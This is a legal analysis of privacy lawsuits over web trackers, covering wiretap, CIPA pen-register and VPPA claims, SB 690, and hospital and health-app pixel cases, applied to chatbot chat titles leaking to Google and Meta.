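The federal Wiretap Act allows an interception if one party to the conversation consents. A chat company that installs a tracker has usually given that consent, so the user's isn't needed. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) requires consent from everyone in the conversation, which is the main reason plaintiffs prefer it when they can use it. Parties also dispute whether a cookie banner or terms of use amount to the user's consent.

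The chat company's consent is a defence to a federal wiretap claim unless the interception was "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". Most judges require a crime or tort beyond the interception itself, since otherwise the exception would apply to every case.

Suppose Google adds the chat title "Employer access to rehab records" to an advertising profile of the woman who asked. Her lawyer would argue that building the profile is a separate invasion of privacy, and that Google intercepted the title in order to build it. Google would argue that it intercepted the title to sell advertising, which is lawful, and not to commit a tort. Judges have accepted each side's argument in different cases. The plaintiffs won on this point at the motion to dismiss in *Brown v. Google* (2021), a suit about private browsing in Chrome, and in *Krzyzek*.

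Plaintiffs suing hospitals can often cite a violation of the federal health privacy law as the crime. That law covers health-care providers, insurers and the companies working for them, so it generally doesn't apply to a general-purpose chatbot, even when someone asks it about an illness. A ChatGPT user who wants to use the exception will usually need to cite some other crime or tort.

### Accidental capture

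The federal law requires intent, which could protect a company whose pixel picks up chat titles by default. *In re Pharmatrak* involved similar facts. Drug companies had hired Pharmatrak to count visitors to their websites, and its code also collected some visitors' personal details, partly because of how one site had built its forms. The federal appeals court in Boston ruled in 2003 that this was interception and that the drug companies had not consented to it. It sent the question of intent back to the trial judge, who ruled for Pharmatrak because the collection had been inadvertent.

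Google and Meta could make the same argument about chat titles. The argument is weaker after a warning, as it is for a chat company accused under section 631 of helping, so the date of a researcher's disclosure letter could be important evidence.

### Confidential conversations

CIPA's section 632 forbids using a device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication, and it does not require that the message be in transit. That makes it attractive to plaintiffs in cases about session replay tools, whose purpose is to record, and in any case where the text had already reached the browser.

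The difficulty is that the conversation must be "confidential", meaning that it takes place in circumstances suggesting that at least one person wants to keep it between the parties. Federal judges generally presume that internet messages don't qualify, because they are written down and easy to pass on. The Assembly committee lists rulings that applied this presumption to emails, text messages and chats.

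A company's promises can overcome the presumption. In *Brown*, Google had told people that its private browsing mode would protect them. The period-tracking app Flo had promised to keep users' health information private, and the case involving the app ended in a 2025 jury verdict against Meta.

A chatbot plaintiff should therefore start with the company's own statements. OpenAI's statement that it doesn't share conversations with marketing partners could help. The notices on private chats could too, although the Davis team found no chat text leaking from that mode. Microsoft would point to its advice that Copilot users not enter confidential data. Survey evidence that people consider chatbot conversations sensitive is unlikely to be enough, because judges have asked for specific circumstances.

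Users expect the chat company to keep a copy of their conversations, since past chats appear in the sidebar. This weakens any claim that they were surprised to be recorded at all, so a plaintiff has to show that they did not expect a third party to record them too.

### Trackers as pen registers

Many chatbots in the audits sent trackers an identifier, a link or an email address but no readable text. Until this autumn, California plaintiffs could bring a claim designed for that kind of data.

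A pen register originally recorded the numbers someone dialled but not what they said, and a trap and trace device recorded the numbers of incoming calls. Congress regulated both in 1986. California copied the definitions in 2015, and the California Penal Code's *Section 638.51* (2024) forbids installing or using either device without a court order, with some exceptions for communications providers. The federal version gives private persons no right to sue, but California's gave them one because of where the Legislature placed it in the code.

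The definition covers any "device or process" that records dialling, routing, addressing or signalling information. In *Greenley*, a suit about location-tracking code inside phone apps, a San Diego judge held that software could be such a process. Plaintiffs' lawyers quickly applied this to websites. They argued that a visitor's browser sends a communication to the site, and a tracker that collects the visitor's IP address records addressing information about that communication.

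Federal judges in California have nearly all accepted the theory when ruling on motions to dismiss. In *Shah v. Fandom* (2024), the website's owner argued that visitors disclose their IP address to any site they open. The judge replied that consent to share the address with the site did not extend to its advertising partners. Judge Breyer refused to let one defendant appeal early because it had not shown substantial disagreement among federal judges, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

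State trial judges mostly disagreed with the federal rulings. One wrote that the plaintiff was "merely describing what happens every time any user accesses any website". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally sides with business, reports that a Los Angeles judge held in *Blaker v. NetScout Systems* on 27 May 2026 that the provisions cover telephones and not software on a commercial website. The law firm Finnegan cautions that the decision doesn't bind anyone else. A few state judges had meanwhile begun to follow the federal rulings.

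#### The Variety ruling

No California appeals court had addressed the question until August 2026, when the Court of Appeal issued a tentative ruling in *Variety Media, LLC v. Superior Court*. A visitor to the entertainment magazine's website had sued over trackers that collected his IP address.

The judges tentatively rejected Variety's main argument, that the law covers only telephones. California wrote the law so that its police could comply with a federal law that already covered the internet, and excluding the internet would have defeated that purpose. The judges also saw no conflict with the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general data law.

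Variety won on a narrower point. The judges reasoned that a pen register records where an outgoing communication is going, while an IP address identifies the person who sent it. The plaintiff had also pointed to fields naming variety.com, the destination of his communication, but the judges could not tell whether the trackers recorded them during that communication or reported on it afterwards. They proposed to let him amend his complaint.

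On a chat page, a tracker's `dl` field holds the page's address, so a plaintiff could argue that the field records exactly where the user's browser went. But the timing question would arise again, because the tracker sends its page-view report after the address has changed. The user's email and cookie identify the sender, so on this reasoning they would not be pen register data. They might instead support a trap and trace claim, which concerns the source of a communication.

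A tentative ruling is not precedent, and the judges can change it after hearing argument, so anyone citing it should check for a final opinion. Two other appeals were pending in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Appeals Court Cases May Finally Provide CIPA Section 638.51 Guidance*. One, against Reuters, was in another division of the state appeals court. In the other, *Drummer v. CoStar Group*, the Ninth Circuit was to consider whether sharing an IP address and similar data causes enough injury for standing.

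### SB 690

The Legislature intervened while the courts were still deciding these claims. State senator Anna Caballero's SB 690 was originally much broader and would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from all of CIPA's main provisions, including sections 631 and 632. It passed the state Senate 35–0 in 2025 and then stalled in the Assembly.

That version would have ended most CIPA claims against chatbots. "Business purpose" in California's data law includes analytics, customer service and finding errors, the kinds of work that Clarity, Intercom and Datadog do. The exemption also covered data that users have a right to stop a company from selling or sharing, so it would have reached many advertising pixels.

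In July 2026 Caballero agreed to narrow the bill to pen register claims. The Assembly then approved it 66–0 and the Senate 40–0 on 28 August, according to PPC Land's *California lawmakers pass SB 690, cutting CIPA tracking lawsuits* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September (WilmerHale, *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law*, 2026).

Under the new law, only the state Attorney General can sue a private company under section 638.51 over conduct on a website or app. The change takes effect on 1 January 2027 and ends pending claims in suits filed during the two years before that date. It doesn't affect cases with a final judgment or claims filed before 2025. BakerHostetler's *Examining the Potential Effects of SB 690* reports that plaintiffs' firms were already preparing constitutional challenges to the retroactive part. The committee had expected these challenges and added a clause to keep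 the rest of the law in force if a court strikes that part down.

#### The arguments

The bill's sponsor, the Alliance for Legal Fairness, argued that a few law firms had turned an old criminal statute into a business. It counted about 600 suits in early 2025 and 4,000 about 18 months later, along with tens of thousands of demand letters. It cited a solo lawyer who had targeted about 40 plumbing and air-conditioning companies around Sacramento on behalf of one plaintiff, also a lawyer. Neither had been a customer of the companies. The Alliance added that the Legislature's own websites used the same tools, and that the California Consumer Privacy Act already governed them by letting people opt out.

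These figures come from an interested party, but the committee shared the basic complaint. In its analysis, it called the pen register law "a poster child for abusive lawsuits", even though it thought the federal judges had probably read the statute correctly.

Opponents objected mainly to the original exemption. A coalition of privacy and civil-liberties groups said it would let companies spy on people for almost any commercial reason, and cited a report that California's health insurance exchange had sent LinkedIn information about whether people were pregnant or blind. Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, argued that opting out on a website controls what the website does but not what the trackers on it do. The committee noted that the data law doesn't let individuals sue when a company ignores an opt-out. Much of this opposition, but not all, no longer applied after Caballero narrowed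 the bill. Ortiz (2026), in *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law*, reported for CalMatters that a measure promoted as help for small businesses also shields large technology companies from lawsuits.

The committee reasoned that pen register suits are mostly over the ordinary running of websites, and that people can still sue under other laws over real surveillance. This holds for a chatbot that leaks prompts, and probably for one that leaks titles, because users can still sue under section 631. It is less convincing for a chatbot that sends a tracker the user's email address and the link to a private chat. Together, these can tie a named person to a particular conversation, which is more than an ordinary website learns from an IP address, yet they may not include any "contents". A pen register claim fitted this situation best, but now only the Attorney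 General can bring one. According to the Alliance, the Attorney General has never enforced CIPA over online activity.

SB 690 does not make the conduct legal, as Nixon Peabody's *California Legislature advances SB 690* (2026) points out. In *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026) expect plaintiffs to rewrite their pen register claims as section 631 claims, and say lawyers are already sending demands under that section, the Wiretap Act and a state computer-fraud law. Many of the rewritten claims will fail, since a plaintiff who chose the pen register theory because no contents were intercepted still has none to support a section 631 claim.

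Section 631 may change. In his signing letter, Newsom asked the Legislature to revisit other parts of CIPA, which Pan and colleagues take to mean the wiretapping provision.

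## Hospital and health-app tracking cases

Patients started suing over trackers several years before chatbot users did, and their cases have gone further in court than other tracking suits about private subjects. One reached a jury in 2025. In another, a federal judge certified four classes of Facebook users in October 2026. Both cases are relevant to how a court might treat a health question that a chatbot passed to Google or Meta. But many of the patients' arguments depend on legal duties that hospitals owe their patients and OpenAI does not owe its users.

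### What hospital websites sent

In June 2022 reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, tested the websites of Newsweek's top 100 American hospitals. On 33 of them, the Meta Pixel sent data to Facebook when someone clicked to schedule an appointment. On a Cleveland hospital's site, that data included the doctor's name and the search term used to find her, "pregnancy termination". The reporters also found the pixel inside the password-protected patient portals of seven health systems, where it sent Facebook the names of volunteers' medications and details of their appointments. Some hospitals removed the code before the article appeared.

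In a broader study published in *Health Affairs* in 2023, researchers led by Ari Friedman at the University of Pennsylvania found third-party tracking on 98.6% of hospital home pages. They had loaded the home pages of 3,747 hospitals in 2021, covering nearly every acute-care hospital outside the federal system. Lawyers often quote the 98.6% figure, but a visit to a home page reveals little about the visitor's health. The Markup tested far fewer sites but produced better evidence for a lawsuit, because its reporters recorded what Facebook received.

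Clym's *Nearly 3 in 4 hospital websites track visitors* (2026) summarises the most recent measurement, a 2026 audit of 59 large hospital and clinic sites by Piwik PRO, an analytics vendor, and Verified Data. The auditors used a browser in California with Global Privacy Control switched on, a setting that tells websites not to sell or share the visitor's data. Advertising or marketing trackers still ran on 43 of the sites (73%), and Google's advertising platform ran on 33.

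The auditors checked which tools ran, not whether any health information left the page, so a hospital could be among the 43 without having disclosed anyone's condition. Piwik PRO and Clym also sell privacy products to website owners. The three studies measured different things on different sites, so their percentages do not establish a trend. Together, the studies show that advertising trackers remained common on hospital sites after four years of publicity and lawsuits.

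### The federal guidance

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the federal health privacy law that binds hospitals and insurers. According to Rijo's *Explaining HIPAA* (2026), Congress passed it in 1996 mainly to keep insurance portable between jobs and to standardise billing, and privacy was secondary.

In December 2022 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, published a bulletin on tracking technologies. HHS told hospitals that they could not let a tracker receive protected health information without the patient's formal authorisation or a contract binding the tracker's owner to HIPAA's rules. Protected health information is, roughly, information that identifies a person and relates to their health, their care or payment for that care.

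Few people disputed that a patient portal contains such information, but hospitals and HHS disagreed about public pages. HHS said a hospital could break the law by letting a tracker combine a visitor's IP address with the fact that the visitor had opened a public page about a particular condition or doctor. The American Hospital Association sued in Texas in 2023, arguing that HHS had read the statute too broadly.

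HHS revised the bulletin in March 2024 and tried to clarify when a visit to a hospital's web page discloses information about the visitor's health. Under the revision, a student who reads a hospital's cancer pages for a term paper discloses nothing about her own health, even if the tracker can identify her. A patient who reads the same pages to get a second opinion on a brain tumour does disclose health information, although the hospital would see identical traffic in both cases.

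In *American Hospital Association v. Becerra* in June 2024, Judge Mark Pittman ruled for the hospitals and vacated the part of an HHS bulletin on online tracking that applied HIPAA to an IP address combined with a visit to certain public web pages. He reasoned that HIPAA protects information about a particular person's health, and that this combination doesn't qualify because it doesn't show why the person visited the page. HHS appealed, then dropped the appeal that August. The ruling left the rest of the bulletin in place, including its treatment of pages behind a login.

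Defendants now cite *Becerra* whenever a complaint rests on public pages. Its reasoning is persuasive when a visitor only opens an article, but weaker when the visitor books an appointment with an oncologist, because that click reveals much of what Pittman thought was missing, the visitor's reason for using the page.

### HIPAA as the crime in a wiretap claim

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA. Congress left enforcement to HHS and, since 2009, to state attorneys general, and federal appeals courts have refused to infer a private right to sue. Patients have instead used HIPAA to get around a defence under the federal Wiretap Act.

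A hospital's own consent normally defeats a federal wiretap claim unless the crime-tort exception applies. HIPAA makes it a crime to knowingly disclose identifiable health information without authorisation. Patients therefore argue that the hospital captured their clicks to disclose them to Meta, and that the disclosure was a separate crime from the capture.

Hospitals argue that they intended to improve their marketing, not to break the law. Patients can persuasively respond that the criminal provision carries a heavier penalty for someone who intends to use the information for commercial advantage, so a profit motive can hardly excuse the crime. Hospitals also argue that the disclosure was not a further act that the capture was meant to serve. This is harder to dismiss, because a pixel captures the data and sends it to Meta in one step.

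Trial judges have disagreed on whether these claims can proceed. In *In re Group Health Plan Litigation* (2023), a Minnesota judge treated the defendant's purpose as a question of fact and let the claim go ahead. In *Kurowski v. Rush* (2024), a Chicago judge who had rejected earlier versions of the complaint allowed the claim once the patient alleged that the trackers had disclosed her doctor's name, location and specialty. A Seattle judge rejected the claim in *Nienaber v. Overlake Hospital* (2024), where the patient herself alleged that the hospital's motive was marketing.

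A patient who sues a tracking company such as Meta must show what that company intended, because the exception depends on the purpose of whoever did the intercepting. In 2022 the judge in the main case against Meta doubted that the exception would apply to a company whose main motive was to make money. The patients could also argue that a hospital that did not know the pixel was sending patient data never consented to Meta taking it, since Meta's terms forbid websites to send it sensitive information.

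### The class action against Meta

The first complaint in what became *In re Meta Pixel Healthcare Litigation* was filed in federal court in San Francisco on 17 June 2022, the day after The Markup's article. The plaintiffs were Facebook users who had visited the websites of their hospitals and doctors. Suing Meta rather than the hospitals let them challenge the pixel on hundreds of sites in a single case.

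#### From the refused injunction to discovery

The plaintiffs first asked Judge William Orrick to order Meta to stop collecting patient data during the case. He refused in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2022). In the same ruling, he treated log-in clicks and descriptive page addresses as the contents of a communication, so the refusal did not decide the strength of the whole case. According to Law360's case page *In Re Meta Pixel Healthcare Litigation*, he called the allegations "troubling".

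A court needs a strong showing before it orders a company to change what it is already doing, and the facts were still in dispute. Meta told Orrick that it already had a system to detect and filter out sensitive health data. Nobody outside the company had yet tested how well the filter worked or whether Meta could do more.

Meta then moved to dismiss the case. At the 2023 hearing, its lawyer argued that website developers were responsible for choosing what data to send and having permission to share it, Courthouse News reported. Orrick let the wiretap claims proceed but cut the number of claims by about half, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Federal Judge Tentatively Advances Meta Pixel Medical Privacy Class Action*. The plaintiffs amended the complaint, and in January 2024 Orrick denied Meta's second motion to dismiss. Cohen Milstein's *In re Meta Pixel Healthcare Litigation*, a page by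 one of the plaintiffs' law firms, emphasises that he declined to dismiss the privacy claims merely because some of the communications took place on public pages.

That ruling came five months before *Becerra*. The two are compatible because Orrick decided whether people could have a privacy interest in what they did on a public page, while Pittman decided what HIPAA covers. A plaintiff relying on the common law of privacy does not have to satisfy HIPAA's definition.

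#### Four classes

The plaintiffs asked for class certification on 30 September 2025, and Orrick granted it on 30 October 2026. Brandon Richards (2026), in *Judge certifies four classes in Meta Pixel health data class action*, describes the classes. They cover Facebook users from 17 June 2018, exactly four years before the first complaint:

- people whose clicks on buttons for patient portals, appointments, bills or diagnostics reached Meta
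- people whose messages identifying a doctor, condition or treatment reached Meta
- people who had a prescription for a drug and communicated with that drug's website
- people whose devices received a Meta cookie or ran Meta's code on a provider's site

All four classes can sue for breach of contract, intrusion on privacy and violation of California's computer-access law. Only the first three have wiretap claims, because a cookie on a device does not prove that Meta received a message. Orrick limited part of the California wiretap claim to communications made from California or with a provider there. He also gave the plaintiffs ten days to revise the class definitions, including by narrowing the device class to exclude two Meta tools that they agreed never affected users' devices.

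The main obstacle was predominance, the rule that questions common to the class must outweigh questions that must be answered separately for each member. At the hearing in June 2026, Meta argued that several issues ruled out a class. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Calls Class Treatment in Health Data Pixel Suit Improper* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' lawyer, Andre Mura, replying that every class member reasonably expected health-care providers not to use tools that shared health information along with data identifying the patient. The court can decide that issue once for the whole class if the legal test is what a reasonable patient would expect, but it may need millions of separate answers if the test depends on what each patient had read and believed.

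Orrick had also asked both sides how anyone could accurately value something that has no market, according to Daily Journal's *Meta class bid turns on value of health data* (2026). Plaintiffs need a way to calculate damages that works across a class, but nobody lawfully sells records of which Facebook users clicked on a hospital's bill.

Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that Orrick rejected Meta's challenge to predominance. Every Facebook user had the same kind of contract with Meta, and the plaintiffs say it contained a promise that Meta's partners must have the legal right to share data before sending it. They also say that the pixel's default settings transmitted protected health information for most of the period, and that Meta never told providers to change them. A jury can examine Meta's wording, defaults and warnings once for everyone, which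 helps explain the ruling.

Meta still blames the providers, saying they control how they install and configure the tool, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Accused of Tracking Patients' Medical Appointments, Prescriptions, and Health Conditions* (2026). Certification means one trial can resolve that dispute for the classes, and Meta may still win.

#### Why other classes failed

Other judges refused to certify tracking classes in 2026, two of them in suits over the same pixel. The results depended a good deal on what the plaintiffs could prove about individual users:

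| Case | Where the tracking happened | Class ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Doe v. Adventist* | A hospital's patient portal and health questionnaire | Appeal court reversed a refusal, July | The hospital's records identified the patients |
| *Lewis v. Magnite* | Many public websites | Refused, July | The company knew only browser codes, and consent varied by site |
| *Smith v. Rack Room Shoes* | A shoe shop's website | Refused, September | No reliable proof that the plaintiffs' own data reached Meta |
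| Planned Parenthood suit | A health organisation's website | Refused | The judge called the common evidence speculative |

Kiefer, Landis and Thomassen (2026), in *CIPA Tracking Cases Hit Class Certification*, explain the contrast between the first two cases. Magnite, an advertising technology company, gave each browser a code but did not know who was using it. The company could look people up only after they found the code on their own computers. Adventist, a hospital system, knew who had logged in to its portal. The patients also offered evidence that the trackers sent the same basic information whenever someone used the portal. The California Court of Appeal decided that common evidence could settle whether those transmissions were illegal, but it did not decide whether they were.

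*Rack Room Shoes* shows that plaintiffs who defeat a motion to dismiss can still lose at class certification. The judge had let the wiretap claims proceed a year earlier, but at certification required evidence that Meta had intercepted these plaintiffs' communications. Proof that the shop used Meta's cookies at the time was not enough, and the plaintiffs lost the whole case for lack of standing. Sensitive subject matter does not make up for weak evidence. The Planned Parenthood judge called the proposed common evidence "speculation and conjecture", according to Law360's *Class Cert. Denied In Planned Parenthood Tracking Tech Row*.

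A class definition built on Meta's own records also does not guarantee certification. In the suit over the pixel on tax-filing websites such as H&R Block, the plaintiffs defined their classes by whose browsing data appeared in a Meta database. Judge P. Casey Pitts refused certification in March 2026, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), which represented Meta. Like the hospital litigation against Meta, the suit concerned private information and the pixel, and it was in the same court. One difference that may matter is HIPAA, which requires a formal authorisation for many disclosures. Clym notes that an ordinary cookie banner cannot replace that authorisation, so the judge in a hospital case has less reason to ask which banner each patient clicked.

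#### Suits against hospitals and pharmacies

Patients have continued to sue the companies that installed the trackers. In June 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín refused to dismiss a California wiretap claim against the online pharmacy Express Scripts. The customer alleged that Meta learned the contents of his communications with the sign-in page before Express Scripts did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026). That allegation is directly relevant to the requirement that someone read the message in transit. The treatment provider in *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* defeated a similar claim, but only after discovery produced evidence of what Meta's computers did and when.

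Law360's *Pa. Hospital Must Face Bulk Of Website Pixel Tracking Row* reports that Warren General Hospital in Pennsylvania must face a state wiretap claim and six others. A Kaiser Permanente member in Seattle instead sued the vendors, Microsoft and Qualtrics, and has asked for national classes. Law360's *Kaiser Member Seeks Class Cert. In Microsoft Site Tracker Suit* describes her claim as covering the health information of millions of patients. Her case is relevant to chatbot suits against Microsoft, since several chatbots run its tools.

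### The Flo Health verdict

*Frasco v. Flo Health*, the suit over the period-tracking app, is the only one of these cases to have produced a jury verdict. New users answered questions about themselves, such as how long their cycles were and whether they wanted to become pregnant. Flo's developers had built Facebook's software kit into the app and created "custom events" that reported what users did. The name of one event, `R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN`, was enough to disclose something about the user.

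The women sued Flo, Google, Meta and the analytics company Flurry in 2021. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) described how the case reached trial in a later order. Flurry settled while the request for class certification was pending. Judge James Donato rejected two of the claims against Google without a trial and let the rest proceed. In May 2025 he certified national and California classes of people who had entered information about menstruation or pregnancy into the app between November 2016 and February 2019. Google then settled before the trial, and Flo settled shortly before the jury began to deliberate, leaving Meta as the only remaining defendant.

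The August 2025 verdict concerned section 632 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which covers eavesdropping and recording. The jury found that Meta had intentionally used an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record the women's conversations, that the women reasonably expected that nobody was doing so, and that Meta did not have the consent of all parties.

Meta's defence was much the same as in the hospital case. Flo's developers had chosen what to send and had named the events, and Meta's terms forbade them to send health information. The jury evidently did not think this made Meta's role unintentional. It also did not matter to the jurors that the "conversation" was a woman tapping answers into an app with no human on the other side.

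A chatbot plaintiff can make good use of that last point, within limits. Juries don't explain their verdicts, and one trial court's verdict doesn't bind other judges. The women in the Flo case could also point to Flo's promise of confidentiality. Flo asked every user the same intimate questions, so Donato could define the class by who had answered them.

The jury decided liability but did not set damages. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict and was exploring its legal options. The other companies' settlements have moved ahead separately. In autumn 2026, Donato said he would approve them and reduce the lawyers' fees, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

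### Defeats in Massachusetts and Washington

The highest courts of two states have ruled against patients because they doubted that using a hospital's public website is the kind of communication a wiretap law protects.

In *Vita v. New England Baptist Hospital* (2024), Kathleen Vita alleged that two Boston hospitals had let Google and Meta record her activity on their websites, where she had looked up doctors, symptoms and procedures for herself and her husband. Massachusetts's 1968 wiretap law is one of the strictest in the country. It requires consent from all parties and makes a violation a crime.

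The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled for the hospitals. Justice Scott Kafker wrote for the majority that the Legislature had been concerned with conversations and messages between people, and that the law was at best ambiguous about whether it covered browsing a website. Courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The majority noted that Vita did not allege that anyone had intercepted patient records or messages to doctors and nurses, and that other laws might still give her a remedy. Justice Dalila Wendlandt dissented, finding the statute's words broad enough to cover the tracking.

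The Washington Supreme Court reached a similar result in October 2026. Three parents had searched the Seattle Children's Hospital site for their children's conditions and later saw related advertisements on Facebook. MediaPost's *Court Sides With Hospital In Battle Over Data Transmissions To Meta* (2026) reports that the justices threw out the wiretap claim. Law360's *Wash. Justices Say Privacy Act Doesn't Bar Hospital Pixel Use* describes the ruling as covering the hospital's public website. Both sides had agreed that the trackers were not on the patient portal.

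The Washington statute protects private communications between "individuals", which gave the hospital an argument that the Massachusetts defendants lacked. At the hearing, the hospital's lawyer asked whether a website is an individual and compared searching the site to looking up a court opinion online. Courthouse News' *Parents say Seattle Children's Hospital spied on their searches* reports that Justice Colleen Melody pressed the parents' lawyer on whether the law would also protect a search for "miscarriage" on Wikipedia. He said it would, and warned that a ruling for the hospital would let companies monitor anything people did on their websites.

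The justices also asked whether the rise of AI chatbots had implications for the case, according to Riley (2026) in *Wash. Justices Float AI Hypotheticals In Hospital Pixel Case*.

### A health question typed into a general chatbot

The woman who asked chat.example whether her employer could find out that she had been in rehab told the service something as private as anything in the hospital cases. If the Meta Pixel sent Meta the title "Employer access to rehab records", she could use only some of the patients' arguments.

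HIPAA generally doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot, so a plaintiff who used one would have to rely on some other crime or tort. This is her largest disadvantage compared with plaintiffs in the hospital cases. If a hospital or insurer runs the chatbot for its patients, however, the same question could be protected health information, so a lawyer should find out at the start who operates the service and for whom.

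Consent is also a harder issue for plaintiffs when HIPAA doesn't apply. A hospital usually cannot rely on a cookie banner to justify disclosing patient information, but chat.example can argue that the user clicked "accept". A class of users may then have to show which banner each member saw. This should be easier than in *Magnite*, since chat.example is one website with one set of banners and policies at a time. A class that sued Meta over titles from a dozen chatbots would face a problem closer to the one in *Magnite*.

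The patients' contract claim against Meta carries over only partly to chatbot users. It depends on Meta's promise that its partners had the legal right to share the data, and the patients argued that the partners lacked that right under HIPAA. A chatbot user might rely on the chat company's own privacy policy, if it denied sharing data for targeted advertising. Such a promise is a less clear legal barrier than HIPAA, but breaking it does call into question the company's right to share the data.

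The content of her message puts her in a stronger position than most hospital website visitors. Pittman objected in *Becerra* that a page visit does not reveal why the visitor came. She gave the reason in her question, where she wrote that she had been in rehab. The title discloses less because it reveals the subject but not whose records she was asking about. Meta could not tell from it whether she was the patient, a relative or a manager.

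The decisions in Massachusetts and Washington make the choice of state important. A chat looks much more like a conversation than a search of a hospital's website does, so a Massachusetts plaintiff could argue that *Vita* concerned only browsing. But the majority in *Vita* contrasted browsing with messages between people, and a chatbot is not a person. Because courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor, a defendant would have a reasonable chance there. Washington's statute refers to individuals, which makes a claim even harder. Federal and California law have no such wording, and the Flo jury found that people had held confidential conversations with an app.

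For a class action, chat.example resembles Adventist's portal. The user signed in, so the company knows who she is, and it stores the conversation, its title and the time. Those records could help meet the demand in *Rack Room Shoes* for proof about the plaintiffs' own data, if someone can also show what the tracker collected from that page on that day. People ask chatbots about all sorts of things, not only health as with Flo, so someone would have to search the stored chats to learn which users had asked about their health, and class members may not welcome that. This doesn't necessarily prevent certification, since Judge Orrick certified a class of people whose messages identified a condition or treatment. A class of everyone whose chat titles reached Meta would avoid the search, but it would include many people who had asked only for recipes.

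Intent may be the least familiar problem. The patients say that Meta knew it was collecting health data, which is plausible when the sender is a cancer hospital. A general chatbot's web address doesn't indicate health data, and a chat title about rehab arrives among titles about holidays and spreadsheets, so Meta could say it didn't know what it was receiving. But Meta told Orrick in 2022 that it had a system for detecting sensitive health data, and that system may have examined chat titles as well. If it did, Meta's records could show which titles it recognised as sensitive and what it did with them, and a plaintiff's lawyer should ask for them in discovery.

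## Claims under the Video Privacy Protection Act

The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 (VPPA) suits web trackers better in one way than the eavesdropping laws the hospital patients had to use, because it forbids a company to reveal which titles a particular customer has requested. On a video page, a pixel often sends Meta the video's title and a number that identifies a Facebook account. A pixel on a chat page can send the chat's title in much the same way, but the VPPA protects only information about videos, so it rarely helps chatbot users.

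### How a video-rental law came to cover pixels

In 1987, shortly before the Senate hearings on Robert Bork's Supreme Court nomination, a Washington newspaper published details of the films his family had rented. A video-shop clerk had given its reporter a list of 146 titles (Kunzelman, 2026, *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*). Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988. It lets customers sue a video company that knowingly tells anyone which videos they requested or obtained. A judge may award at least $2,500 without proof of financial loss, as well as punitive damages and legal fees.

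Few people used the VPPA in its first two decades. The Retail Litigation Center (2026), a trade group for retailers, found only five published opinions between 1988 and 2008 that involved a VPPA claim. It counted 61 suits from 2008 to 2021 and another 61 in 2022.

Most of the new suits concern the Meta Pixel. When someone signed in to Facebook opens a video page in the same browser, the pixel sends Meta the page's address and Facebook's `c_user` cookie. The address often includes the video's title, and the cookie contains the person's Facebook account number. Plaintiffs say anyone can add that number to Facebook's web address to open the person's profile. They argue that the pixel therefore discloses what a person watched, as the clerk did when he handed over Bork's list.

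A VPPA plaintiff avoids several of the problems with a wiretap claim. The plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone intercepted a message in transit, and the website's consent is no defence. A video service that sent the same data to Meta from its own server would have disclosed it just as clearly. But the plaintiff can sue only the video company under the Act, not Meta for receiving the data.

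### Who is a video provider

The VPPA applies to anyone "engaged in the business" of renting, selling or delivering "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". Judges have generally accepted that this includes streaming services such as Netflix and Hulu. They disagree about businesses that merely have some videos on their websites.

Two appeals courts ruled in 2025 that cinemas are not video providers. In *Osheske v. Silver Cinemas*, the Ninth Circuit held that selling tickets to a screening is not renting, selling or delivering the film. In *Christopherson v. Cinema Entertainment*, which concerned trailers on a cinema's website, the Eighth Circuit reasoned that the company's business was selling tickets and showing films, "not posting free movie trailers" (National Law Review, *2025 Video Privacy Protection Act Litigation Year in Review*, 2025). The plaintiff's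 reading would have made any business with a video advertisement on its site a video provider.

Judge Raymond Randolph of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, went further in a separate opinion the same year. He argued that short online clips are not "similar" to cassettes because the viewer receives a stream of data rather than an object. Taken literally, that reasoning would exclude Netflix too. Other judges are unlikely to adopt his argument in full, because Congress amended the VPPA in 2013 to let customers of online video services share their viewing on social media, which suggests that the law covers those services.

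Suits against companies that sell videos have a better chance. In December 2025 a Florida judge refused to dismiss a claim against Zumba, which sells prerecorded dance workouts on its website. National Law Review's *FIT FOR A LAWSUIT?* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs alleged the site ran pixels from Meta and Pinterest.

### Who is a consumer

Only a "consumer" can sue. The law defines a consumer as anyone who rents, buys or subscribes to a video provider's "goods or services". Someone who watches a free video without signing up for or buying anything is not a consumer, and both sides in the current Supreme Court case accept this. They disagree about whether the definition covers people who bought or subscribed to something other than a video.

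Michael Salazar signed up for free email newsletters from the National Basketball Association (NBA) and 247Sports, a college sports site owned by Paramount, and then watched videos on their websites. He sued the NBA and Paramount under the Act. In *Salazar v. NBA* (2024), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that signing up for the newsletter made him a consumer. The Seventh Circuit took the same view in *Gardner v. Me-TV* (2025), a suit by people who had created free accounts on a classic television site. The court added that buying a sweatshirt or a coffee mug from the company would also have been enough.

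In April 2025 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, ruled against Salazar in the Paramount case. It held that a person must rent, buy or subscribe to videos or something similar to be a "consumer" under the Act. The D.C. Circuit agreed that August in *Pileggi v. Washington Newspaper Publishing*. The newsletter in that case contained videos, but the plaintiff's complaint was about the disclosure of other videos she had watched on the website.

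#### Salazar at the Supreme Court

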